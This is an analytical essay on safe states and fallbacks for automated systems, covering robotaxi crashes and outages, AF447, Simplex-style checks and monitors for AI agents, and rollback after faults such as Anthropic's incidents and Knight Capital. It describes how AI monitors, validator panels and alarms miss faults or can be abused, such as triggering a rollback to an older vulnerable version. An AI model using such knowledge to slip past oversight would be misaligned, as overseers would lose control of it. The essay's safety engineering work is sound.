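On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
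| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and starts to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, and she survived with serious injuries. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip.

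Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors found by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car failed to locate the pedestrian, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. The car's body partly hid her from its lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a trigger that detected only such failures would not have fired.

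The stop at 1.78 seconds was safer than anything the car did next. The car moved on because a car at the kerb is usually safer than one in a traffic lane. That rule is reasonable after most faults, but it was dangerous here because a person was under the car. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still until it has located every vulnerable person, and that it wait briefly for remote help. He also suggests that public criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic may have led Cruise's designers to favour having the car move quickly.

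Research on Simplex supports waiting. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller for simulated cars that switches to its safety controller on a quick estimate of the danger, but searches through many possible futures before it switches back. It has time for the slower calculation because the safety controller is driving in the meantime. The same reasoning would have kept the Cruise car where it was, but it fails when waiting is itself dangerous, as it was in San Francisco two years later.

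### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many stopped in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in already jammed streets. Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

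Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to company data reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Waymo's representative told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), which may be accurate, but even a few obstructions can lead to a death.

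A simple model with invented numbers shows how a cautious rule, under which cars stop and wait after asking for help, can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Ten requests arrive each minute, so cars hardly wait. Then a power cut makes every moving car ask once every 20 minutes. At first 50 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows until 600 cars are stopped. The 400 still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with, but each stopped car waits half an hour for its answer.

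Each of those stops is sensible for the car that makes it, because other drivers can usually get around one stationary car, but they can't get around ten at the same junction. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking other robotaxis, and Smith points out that staff may have to free particular cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. A stop that is safe for one car can therefore be unsafe for a fleet, and a safety case based only on individual cars will not cover that risk.

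Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders. In the model above, halving the requests would still leave 200 cars waiting ten minutes each, and the queue would disappear only if each car sent at most one request every 50 minutes. With fewer requests, the cars would also make more decisions without the confirmations meant to check them. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

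The remedy addresses power cuts, but other events can also stop a whole fleet. On November 18, 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it paused rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A robotaxi fleet does have a safe state, with the cars parked at their depots, but they have to get there while the roads are still clear, so pausing before the storms was a better fallback.

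Better records of where each car stopped, for how long, and whom it blocked would help researchers judge how safe these stops are. The UN adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, with requirements for monitoring and reporting, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But two months earlier, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) had noted that the text did not define an unsafe place or require a report when a car reached its minimal risk condition in one. If that gap remains, regulators will hear about cars that fail to stop but not about cars that stop in front of an ambulance. Operators could also simulate the whole fleet during an earthquake, with the phone network down, to see how many streets it would block.

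### Handing control to a person

When a machine has no safe state of its own, designers often hand control to a human. A Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals the person to take over. If nobody responds for long enough, the car may stop in its path.

Air France flight 447 shows that handing control to humans can fail even when they are professionals. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the flight controls dropped into a reduced mode that no longer protected against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The aircraft could still fly, and valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes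 after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

In its 2012 final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, found that the crew never identified the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. Neither copilot had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. In Simplex terms, the aircraft was in a recoverable state when the autopilot disconnected, but nobody had checked whether the baseline controller, here a surprised crew with contradictory instruments, could recover from it. Prolonged automation makes the problem worse because pilots must still handle rare emergencies without the practice that routine flying would give them.

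To prepare pilots for the handover, the BEA recommended more practice in manual flying and stall recovery, and regulators in the United States and Europe later required such training. This is a good solution for airlines, which can regularly send their pilots to a simulator, but car owners will not attend such training.

Many car designers therefore try to avoid the handover. SAE International allows a Level 4 car to refuse to give a person control if that lowers the risk of a crash. But some automated cars still depend on people. According to Smith, a robotaxi arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane until remote staff respond, where a human driver would not. Removing people also means that nobody in the car can intervene, and Koopman thinks that a safety supervisor in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging.

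To find out which side is right about a given automated system, researchers could have people monitor it for hours, introduce a rare fault without warning, and compare their results with those of an automatic stop in the same situations. Researchers would learn little about accidents like flight 447 from a test that participants expect.

### Refusing, stopping and using an older model

General-purpose AI has no obvious safe state equivalent to a car stopping on the hard shoulder. Its developers mostly choose between having the system refuse a request, stop the work, or pass the work to an older model, and each of these can do harm.

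*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a company's database storage less than 80% full. It finds a backup disk at 95%, misunderstands a folder called "active", and deletes the only current restore points. A safeguard would be right to block this command, but the disk would still be at 95%, and new backups could fail if it filled up. Refusing is safe here only until the disk is full, so somebody has to take over the problem before then.

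Stopping halfway can also leave a system exposed. Suppose an agent opens a firewall to test a connection and an operator halts it before it closes the firewall. The company's database remains exposed to the internet after the agent has stopped. Software engineers can sometimes build a safe state into the task. A database transaction, for example, makes either all of its changes or none of them, and an agent could prepare its work on a copy and then replace the original in one step. This doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

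An older model would also inherit the open firewall and any malicious instructions that had misled the model it replaced. Opus 4.8 may be less useful to an attacker than Fable 5, but that doesn't mean it can finish a data migration that another model left half done.

### Why nobody can draw the recoverable region

The Simplex rule for the braking car uses only two numbers, the gap and the speed. Physics predicts how both will change, a collision is easy to define, and full braking helps in nearly every situation. None of this holds for an office agent that reads email, edits files and spends money. Its situation includes what other people know and how they will react. Nobody has an inequality that tells whether a message will mislead a customer, and no single action makes things better from every state.

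*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a 2026 position paper, adds that designers cannot list in advance all the ways such agents might fail, so tests alone cannot give the assurance that safety-critical uses demand. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers Simplex a relevant model but calls adapting it to language-model agents an open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware.

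Engineers can still define a recoverable region for some parts of an agent's work. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and can overspend it because they act independently. Suppose they have spent $95,000 and each is about to pay a bill of $4,000. Either payment alone would be fine, but both together would bring the total to $103,000. This is a small version of the robotaxi problem. The solution is to approve a payment only if it keeps the total that both agents have spent and promised within $100,000. The recoverable region is then every state in which that total is at most $100,000, and the baseline controller is a rule that approves no further payments.

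This limit holds however badly the agents reason, as long as every payment goes through the check. But an agent could still spend the whole budget on the wrong supplier.

### Can a formal model cover enough of the world?

The most ambitious attempt to extend such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Its plan starts with a mathematical model of the part of the world where an AI system will act, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A powerful AI must then submit its proposed solution with a proof that, according to the model, the risk stays below an agreed limit. A much simpler program checks the proof. While the system runs, monitors compare the real world with the model, and a verified backup takes over if the two diverge.

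The best argument for the plan is that it does not require modelling everything. A grid operator, for example, already has equations for power flows and legal limits on voltage and frequency. If AI can do valuable work in many such fields, society could get much of the benefit without trusting an AI's judgement. The powerful AI can also help write the models, as long as people check them.

Zheng and colleagues favour a similar division of labour for robots and vehicles. Foundation models would help to build an explicit model of objects, their relations and the rules, but would not control the machine directly. They also explain that this approach is limited because, in an open environment, the link between sensor data and the concepts in the model is often incomplete, and better perception alone cannot remove that uncertainty. For example, if the world model had left out the woman under the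 car, even a perfect proof about that model would still have allowed the car to pull over.

The backup has to be safe when the world no longer matches the model, but the proof of its safety also depends on a model. For a grid, engineers can give the backup a simpler model with wider margins, as Wang and colleagues did for damaged machines. For an assistant that does whatever people ask, nobody has yet proposed a backup that would be safe in every situation where it might have to take over. I find the case for Safeguarded AI convincing for grids and factories, but much weaker for general assistants.

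### What the 2026 proposals tested

Several groups have nevertheless begun to put agents behind checks that resemble Simplex. *Soteria* (2026) makes an agent write a complete plan before it uses any tool. A verifier compares the plan with formal rules, which a language model helps draft and people check against the written policy. If the plan fails, the agent gets a diagnosis and a limited number of attempts to repair it. The system also enforces the rules while the agent works. In tests on several combinations of models and benchmarks, agents' task completion rates were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

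The weak point of *Soteria* is its fallback. When no plan passes completely, it uses the one it could verify best, whereas Black-Box Simplex would continue with the last plan that passed. Checks during the work may catch problems the verifier could not, but the agent still uses its least certain plans for its hardest tasks. The gain in completed tasks is also stronger evidence that the system is useful than that it is safe.

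He and Yu let a panel of AI validators vote on each change an agent proposes to a cloud system. The validators come from different model families and play different roles, such as security auditor, and some can veto a change. In 500 invented scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator. These figures exclude ambiguous cases, on which the validators would be most likely to err. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. The design has the same weakness as N-version programming, since validators trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Rejecting a change leaves the cloud system as it was, which is safe only if the system wasn't already in trouble.

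Designers have a firmer fallback when they can use physics to check a system's actions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of agents. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. In simulations of airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of runs that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 attempts. A failed simulation harms nobody, though, so this large gain is weak evidence that the fallback would protect people. For nuclear reactor control, where protection would matter most, several parts of the system are still research goals. The team sees no place for language models in automating consequential safety decisions.

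*ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice to industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent judge from Simplex, but states that it does not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees.

None of these results shows that an agent had a safe state to fall back to when its work went wrong. A direct test would interrupt agents at random points in realistic tasks, apply the planned fallback, and have experts assess the damage an hour and a day later. The same tasks would also have to run without interruption, to check whether the fallback does more harm than the fault. Supporters of formal models could go further and have outsiders devise the emergencies after the model is finished. If the monitors detected nearly all of them and the backup handled them, sceptics would have to soften their position, at least for that kind of work.

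## Can the switch be made in time?

Even when a safe state exists, a system has to reach it before it does serious harm. Somebody or something must first detect the fault, decide to act on it and carry out the switch. The fallback is therefore in time only if

T_detect + T_decide + T_switch < T_harm

where T_harm is the time from the start of the fault to serious harm.

The braking car meets this condition because its decision module predicts where the car is heading. The module triggers the brakes 42.8 metres from the wall, while the car is still safe. Nobody can predict a chatbot's next bad answer in this way, so its operators can detect bad answers only after they have reached users.

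A chatbot's harm often builds up gradually, so operators can gain time by limiting how many conversations a new version handles. A faulty version that serves 1% of conversations takes 100 hours to affect as many as it would in one hour at full release. This doesn't help with an agent that can delete a database, because a single command does all the damage and only a check on each action is fast enough to prevent it.

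### From a fifth of a second to a month

Wang and colleagues simulated an aircraft that suddenly becomes unstable when it is physically damaged. Their monitor raises an alarm when the aircraft's motion departs from the model by more than normal disturbances could explain. It detected the damage within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs with different starting conditions.

Web services can notice plain errors within minutes because software can count failed requests. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), up to about 10% of requests to all its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, and the company posted a public notice six minutes later. Requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing at about that rate until 19:20. When Fable 5.2 returned errors on November 27, the company fixed the fault six minutes after its first notice, according to Anthropic's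 *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

Worse answers take much longer to notice. OpenAI took four days to start rolling back its GPT-4o update, and in 2025 Anthropic took a month to fix a routing fault that made some of Claude's answers worse.

### What a trigger can watch

| What the trigger watches | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | The gap between a car and a wall | Harm that no sensor measures, such as a misleading answer |
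| Unfamiliar inputs | A street scene unlike any in the training data | Ordinary requests that the system now handles badly |
| Disagreement between components | Two obstacle detectors with different results | Mistakes that both components make |
| Outputs, through a classifier | A filter for dangerous biology | Faults that nobody trained it to recognize |
| User complaints | A rise in thumbs-down ratings | Harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
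| Human judgement | A tester's sense that a model is "off" | Rare faults, and faults that appear only in long use |

Physical limits give the fastest triggers, but few AI products have such limits. The nearest equivalent is a check on the form of a command. Wang and colleagues also switch controllers when the main controller's command arrives late or has the wrong data type, and an operator could check an agent's tool calls in the same way. This check would not catch a well-formed command to delete the wrong folder.

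A detector for unfamiliar inputs can fire before the system has produced any bad output, but it doesn't help when the inputs are ordinary and the system itself has changed. Customers who reach a model through an API can at least detect such a change with a method from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Once an hour, software requests a single token (a word or part of one) and records the probabilities the model assigned to the candidate tokens. If these probabilities shift, the model or the software that serves it has probably changed.

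The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked some providers for confirmation, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details. A shift in probabilities doesn't show that the answers got worse, so it is a poor reason to switch without first running quality tests.

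Complaints and human judgement are slow and hard to turn into an alarm. But they can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, which a classifier or a numerical limit usually can't.

### How many answers it takes to notice

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which a rule tracks a stream of scores and raises an alarm when they no longer look like the baseline. Making any such rule more sensitive catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms from noise.

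Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are normally bad and an update raises this to 3%. To compare the old and new versions, the operator needs about this many answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.03. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% (80% power). This requires about 3,800 answers per group. Detecting a rise to only 2.5% would require about 13,800, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

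A popular chatbot produces 3,800 answers in moments, but the calculation assumes that someone can judge each one correctly. At three minutes per answer, one person would need 380 hours to judge both groups. An automatic grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the measured rate of bad answers would rise from 6.3% to 6.95%, and the operator would need about 23,000 answers per group to detect the rise.

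Subtle faults are worse, because a single answer may not reveal them. A warm reply to a business plan is flattery only if the plan is bad, and the grader may not know whether it is. An assistant that has forgotten why it chose an approach may still make edits that each look reasonable. If the grader also prefers flattering answers, more data will only make the operator more confident that the update was an improvement.

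Operators can check for a rise in bad answers after every answer, without waiting for a fixed number. In one version of a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, each bad answer adds 40 points to a running total and each good one subtracts 1, but the total never falls below zero. The total tends to fall when 2% of answers are bad and rise when 3% are. If the alarm sounds at 500 points, it will catch a rise from 2% to 3% after about 1,800 answers on average, with a false alarm about once in 78,000 answers. The method depends on an accurate estimate of the normal rate. If that rate is really 2.2%, false alarms will come about four times as often, and in a system that keeps learning, the normal rate will not stay fixed.

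Developers can detect much smaller losses if they run the same questions on both versions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) count only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each should get about half of these right. Suppose both versions get about half of all the questions right and disagree on 10% of them. By their formula, a test needs about 6,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy, whereas comparing only the overall scores would take about 31,000.

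Kübler and colleagues measured a drop of 0.79% on a compressed version of the model Llama 3.1 8B. Chance alone would produce a drop that large less than once in 50,000 tests. They could detect drops as small as 0.3%. But the method needs questions with known answers, and it can't detect a fault that appears only in sessions the test doesn't include.

### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

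Suppose an agent damages a customer's data in one session out of 10,000. A classifier catches 99% of these sessions and wrongly flags only 1% of the normal ones. Out of a million sessions, 100 are faulty and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal sessions, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

Adding a second classifier of the same quality would help a lot if its mistakes were independent. It would confirm 98 of the real alarms and 100 of the false ones, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be real. In practice the two classifiers would probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

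The total number of alarms is little help in detecting an increase in a fault this rare. If the million sessions are one day's traffic and the fault becomes twice as common, the classifier raises 99 more alarms that day, but chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 100.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the trigger does. Anthropic could accept Fable 5's wide safety margin because a false alarm usually gives one user a weaker answer. But it would make no sense to roll back a whole service for each of 10,000 alarms.

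### August and September 2025: three faults at once

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse at about the same time.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routing system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | August 5 | From September 4 |
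| Servers with Google's TPU chips had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | August 25 | September 2 |
| New code exposed a bug in the TPU compiler | The model sometimes lost the likeliest next word | August 25–26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

At first the routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too, while other users noticed nothing.

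In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, a deeper problem in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the problem there.

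Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first described the faults on September 9, five weeks after the routing fault began, and that entry listed only two. The company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to passages quoted in Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, described the complaints as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

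Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of Sonnet 4's answers were normally bad, but 12% were bad when they came from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would rise only to 2.08%, and engineers would have to judge about 490,000 answers per group to detect the change. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the overall rate would be 3.6%, and they would need about 1,700 answers per group. If they had known to compare the two kinds of server, about 100 answers from each would have been enough.

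The faults were therefore much easier to detect for anyone who knew where to look. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect user reports with recent changes to its infrastructure. An operator that records the server, software build and settings behind every answer can make that connection automatically.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and began work on tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected to the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. He has a point, but a unit test would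 have caught the compiler bug only if it happened to recreate the conditions that triggered it.

### March and April 2026: three changes to the product

The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 were a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept clearing the assistant's old reasoning, and a line in the prompt that limited the length of its answers. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

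| Change | Models affected | In place for | What internal tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 34 days | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
| Session bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 15 days | Nothing |
| Prompt line | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 4 days | Nothing at first, then a 3% drop in one evaluation from a broader set |

The lower effort setting lasted longest, although it was the easiest to detect. Anthropic had announced it inside the product, and users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. The company therefore spent most of the 34 days deciding whether to reverse the change.

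The session bug was hard to find, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle. A separate change in how the product displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues also complicated the search. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also made requests take more computation, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. This faster usage was a possible clue, since software can measure usage without judging any answers.

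Some customers routinely worked in sessions that had been idle for an hour or more, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in sessions like these than in new ones. He would have learned little about his own work from a test suite made up mostly of new sessions.

Users also found evidence in their own logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match. This kind of measure is a promising trigger because software can count how often an agent reads a file before changing it, even when nobody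 can tell whether the change was good.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It now runs broad evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effect. Any change that might lower the model's intelligence will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which it runs before wider release. The company also improved its automated code review after a retrospective test in which Opus 4.7, given enough of the surrounding code, found the session bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

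These remedies fit the faults well, but a soak period, like the weeks of internal testing the prompt line went through, helps only if somebody measures the right thing during it.

### When to hand control back

Ending a fallback too early can be as bad as starting it too late. Wang and colleagues' procedure ends with the switch to the safe controller and has no step for switching back, but operators of most products eventually want to return to the better system.

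The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the alarm clears, but this can make the braking car switch rapidly between braking and accelerating. The decision module triggers the brakes when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 42.8 metres from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the car has slowed to 19.5 m/s and is 40.83 metres away, just above the new threshold of 40.77 metres, so the advanced controller regains control. The car accelerates, and after another tenth of a second the module has to brake again.

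The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for leaving the advanced controller and returning to it. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. If the car's advanced controller could resume only when the distance exceeded the normal threshold by ten metres, the car would brake to a stop 2.8 metres from the wall and stay there until it had a new route. A wider gap between the two thresholds makes the system switch less often but keeps it on its weaker controller for longer.

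Hysteresis alone doesn't work for a rollback. Once the old version is running, the rate of bad answers falls because the faulty version has gone, so the fall isn't evidence that anyone has repaired it. Suppose monitoring takes two hours to detect the fault, and an automatic rule restores the new version after one quiet hour. Users would then get the faulty version two-thirds of the time. If the waiting time doubled after each failed attempt to restore the new version, the share over the first four rounds would be about a third. Requiring a person's approval after one failed attempt would be better still.

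Evidence for switching back has to come from the system that would be restored. Neural Simplex collects it by running the main controller in shadow mode. A chatbot's developer can replay the conversations that went wrong, then release the repaired version to a small share of users. The minimum wait before switching back should be long enough to collect this evidence. For example, a team that can judge 1,000 answers a day needs nearly eight days to compare two groups of 3,800 answers.

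### Automatic triggers or human decisions

No pilot can diagnose damage and change controllers within 0.2 seconds, so flight control needs an automatic trigger. Automation can also help when people have plenty of time, because they may not use it well. OpenAI's managers launched the GPT-4o update despite their testers' unease, and Anthropic kept an unpopular setting for a month while it adjusted the interface. If a team sets a threshold before launch, it will find it harder to explain away bad results afterwards.

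Supporters of human decisions can answer that no automatic trigger covered the fault in either of Anthropic's cases. Users noticed the decline, and engineers worked out the cause. Automatic triggers can also be abused. If a burst of flagged requests is enough to roll back a service, an attacker can send one to bring back an old version with a known security hole.

In the base-rate example, there are 101 false alarms for every real one, so switching automatically after every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a necessary switch is more than 101 times the harm caused by an unnecessary one. A brief pause before an agent deletes files probably meets this condition, but taking a new model away from every user after one alarm almost certainly doesn't.

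Operators can therefore automate the steps that cause little disruption and leave the more disruptive ones to people. An alarm might immediately stop a rollout from spreading, block an agent's irreversible actions, and alert someone with the authority to order a full rollback. This works only if that person answers, and too many simultaneous requests for help can create a backlog, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco. The team should decide beforehand what the system will do if nobody responds within, say, 15 minutes. If waiting is more dangerous than an unnecessary rollback, the rollback should go ahead.

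## Does going back undo the harm?

Even a timely rollback changes only the system. Suppose a faulty update makes an online shop's AI assistant grant a refund to anyone who asks. The shop restores the previous version after a week, but four effects of the faulty one remain.

| What remains | In the shop | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions already taken | The shop has paid out the money | Asking customers to pay it back |
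| Data and memory | Notes in customers' files say that they are entitled to refunds | Finding and deleting every such note |
| Other software that has adjusted | The accounting program now expects a refund code that the old assistant does not produce | Changing the accounting program back as well |
| Users who have adjusted | Customers have learned to ask for refunds | Explaining the change and putting up with complaints |

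The notes can even bring the fault back, because the old assistant will read them too.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software update, and an attempt to roll back made matters worse. The software was an ordinary program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US market regulator's order on the case, gives the sequence of events:

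1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, which from then on would never have known when to stop.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
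4. In the last days of July, Knight installed the new code on seven of its eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked.
5. On August 1 the first orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out orders without end.
6. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started there too.

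In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

Removing the new code looks like sound practice, since Google's engineers also undo a suspect change before investigating it, but it failed because the rollback was only partial. All eight servers now ran the old software but were receiving orders meant for the new software. The old version had been harmless in July only because no order carried the flag, and nobody had tested it with orders that did. A complete rollback would also have stopped the new kind of order from coming in. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been simpler, but the SEC found that Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do that.

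Neither step would have reversed the trades. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

An operator who restores last month's AI model but keeps this month's tools and prompts has also created a combination that nobody has tested.

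### Undo for AI agents

Rolling back an agent's own view of a task is easy, because software can cut the latest messages from the agent's context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) contrasts this with the outside world, where going back depends on the kind of action. Reading a file changes nothing, and renaming one can be exactly reversed. Charging a credit card can't be exactly reversed, but a refund may compensate for it well enough, unless the customer has had to pay an overdraft fee in the meantime. If an agent emails a secret to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone.

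Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed building undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so the agent should act first and the user should be able to reverse it. Their system goes about this differently for each kind of target:

- For web services, it looks up the opposite of each command in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model proposes one, and the system records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time.
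- For databases, the model can write a reverse command, which the system tries out on a small mock database. Alternatively, the system can hold the change open until the user approves it. This guarantees a way back but can make other users wait.
- For files, it saves versions with Git, a standard tool for programmers, and confines the agent to the folder that Git is tracking.

Some actions cannot be undone, so the system also limits the damage an agent can do. A user might let it read email but not send any. The agent's code also runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task needs. A sandbox protects very well while the agent experiments, but the user usually wants a real change, which the agent has to make outside the sandbox.

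Compensating actions come from 1980s database research, in which a long job, called a saga, is a series of steps that each have a matching repair. *POLAR* (2026) summarizes two systems that apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM (2025) prepares the repairs when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. The order matters because an agent that has opened an account and paid money into it must take the money out before closing it. In STRATUS (2026), a separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken and can reverse them. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect such a rollback only after the agent has acted.

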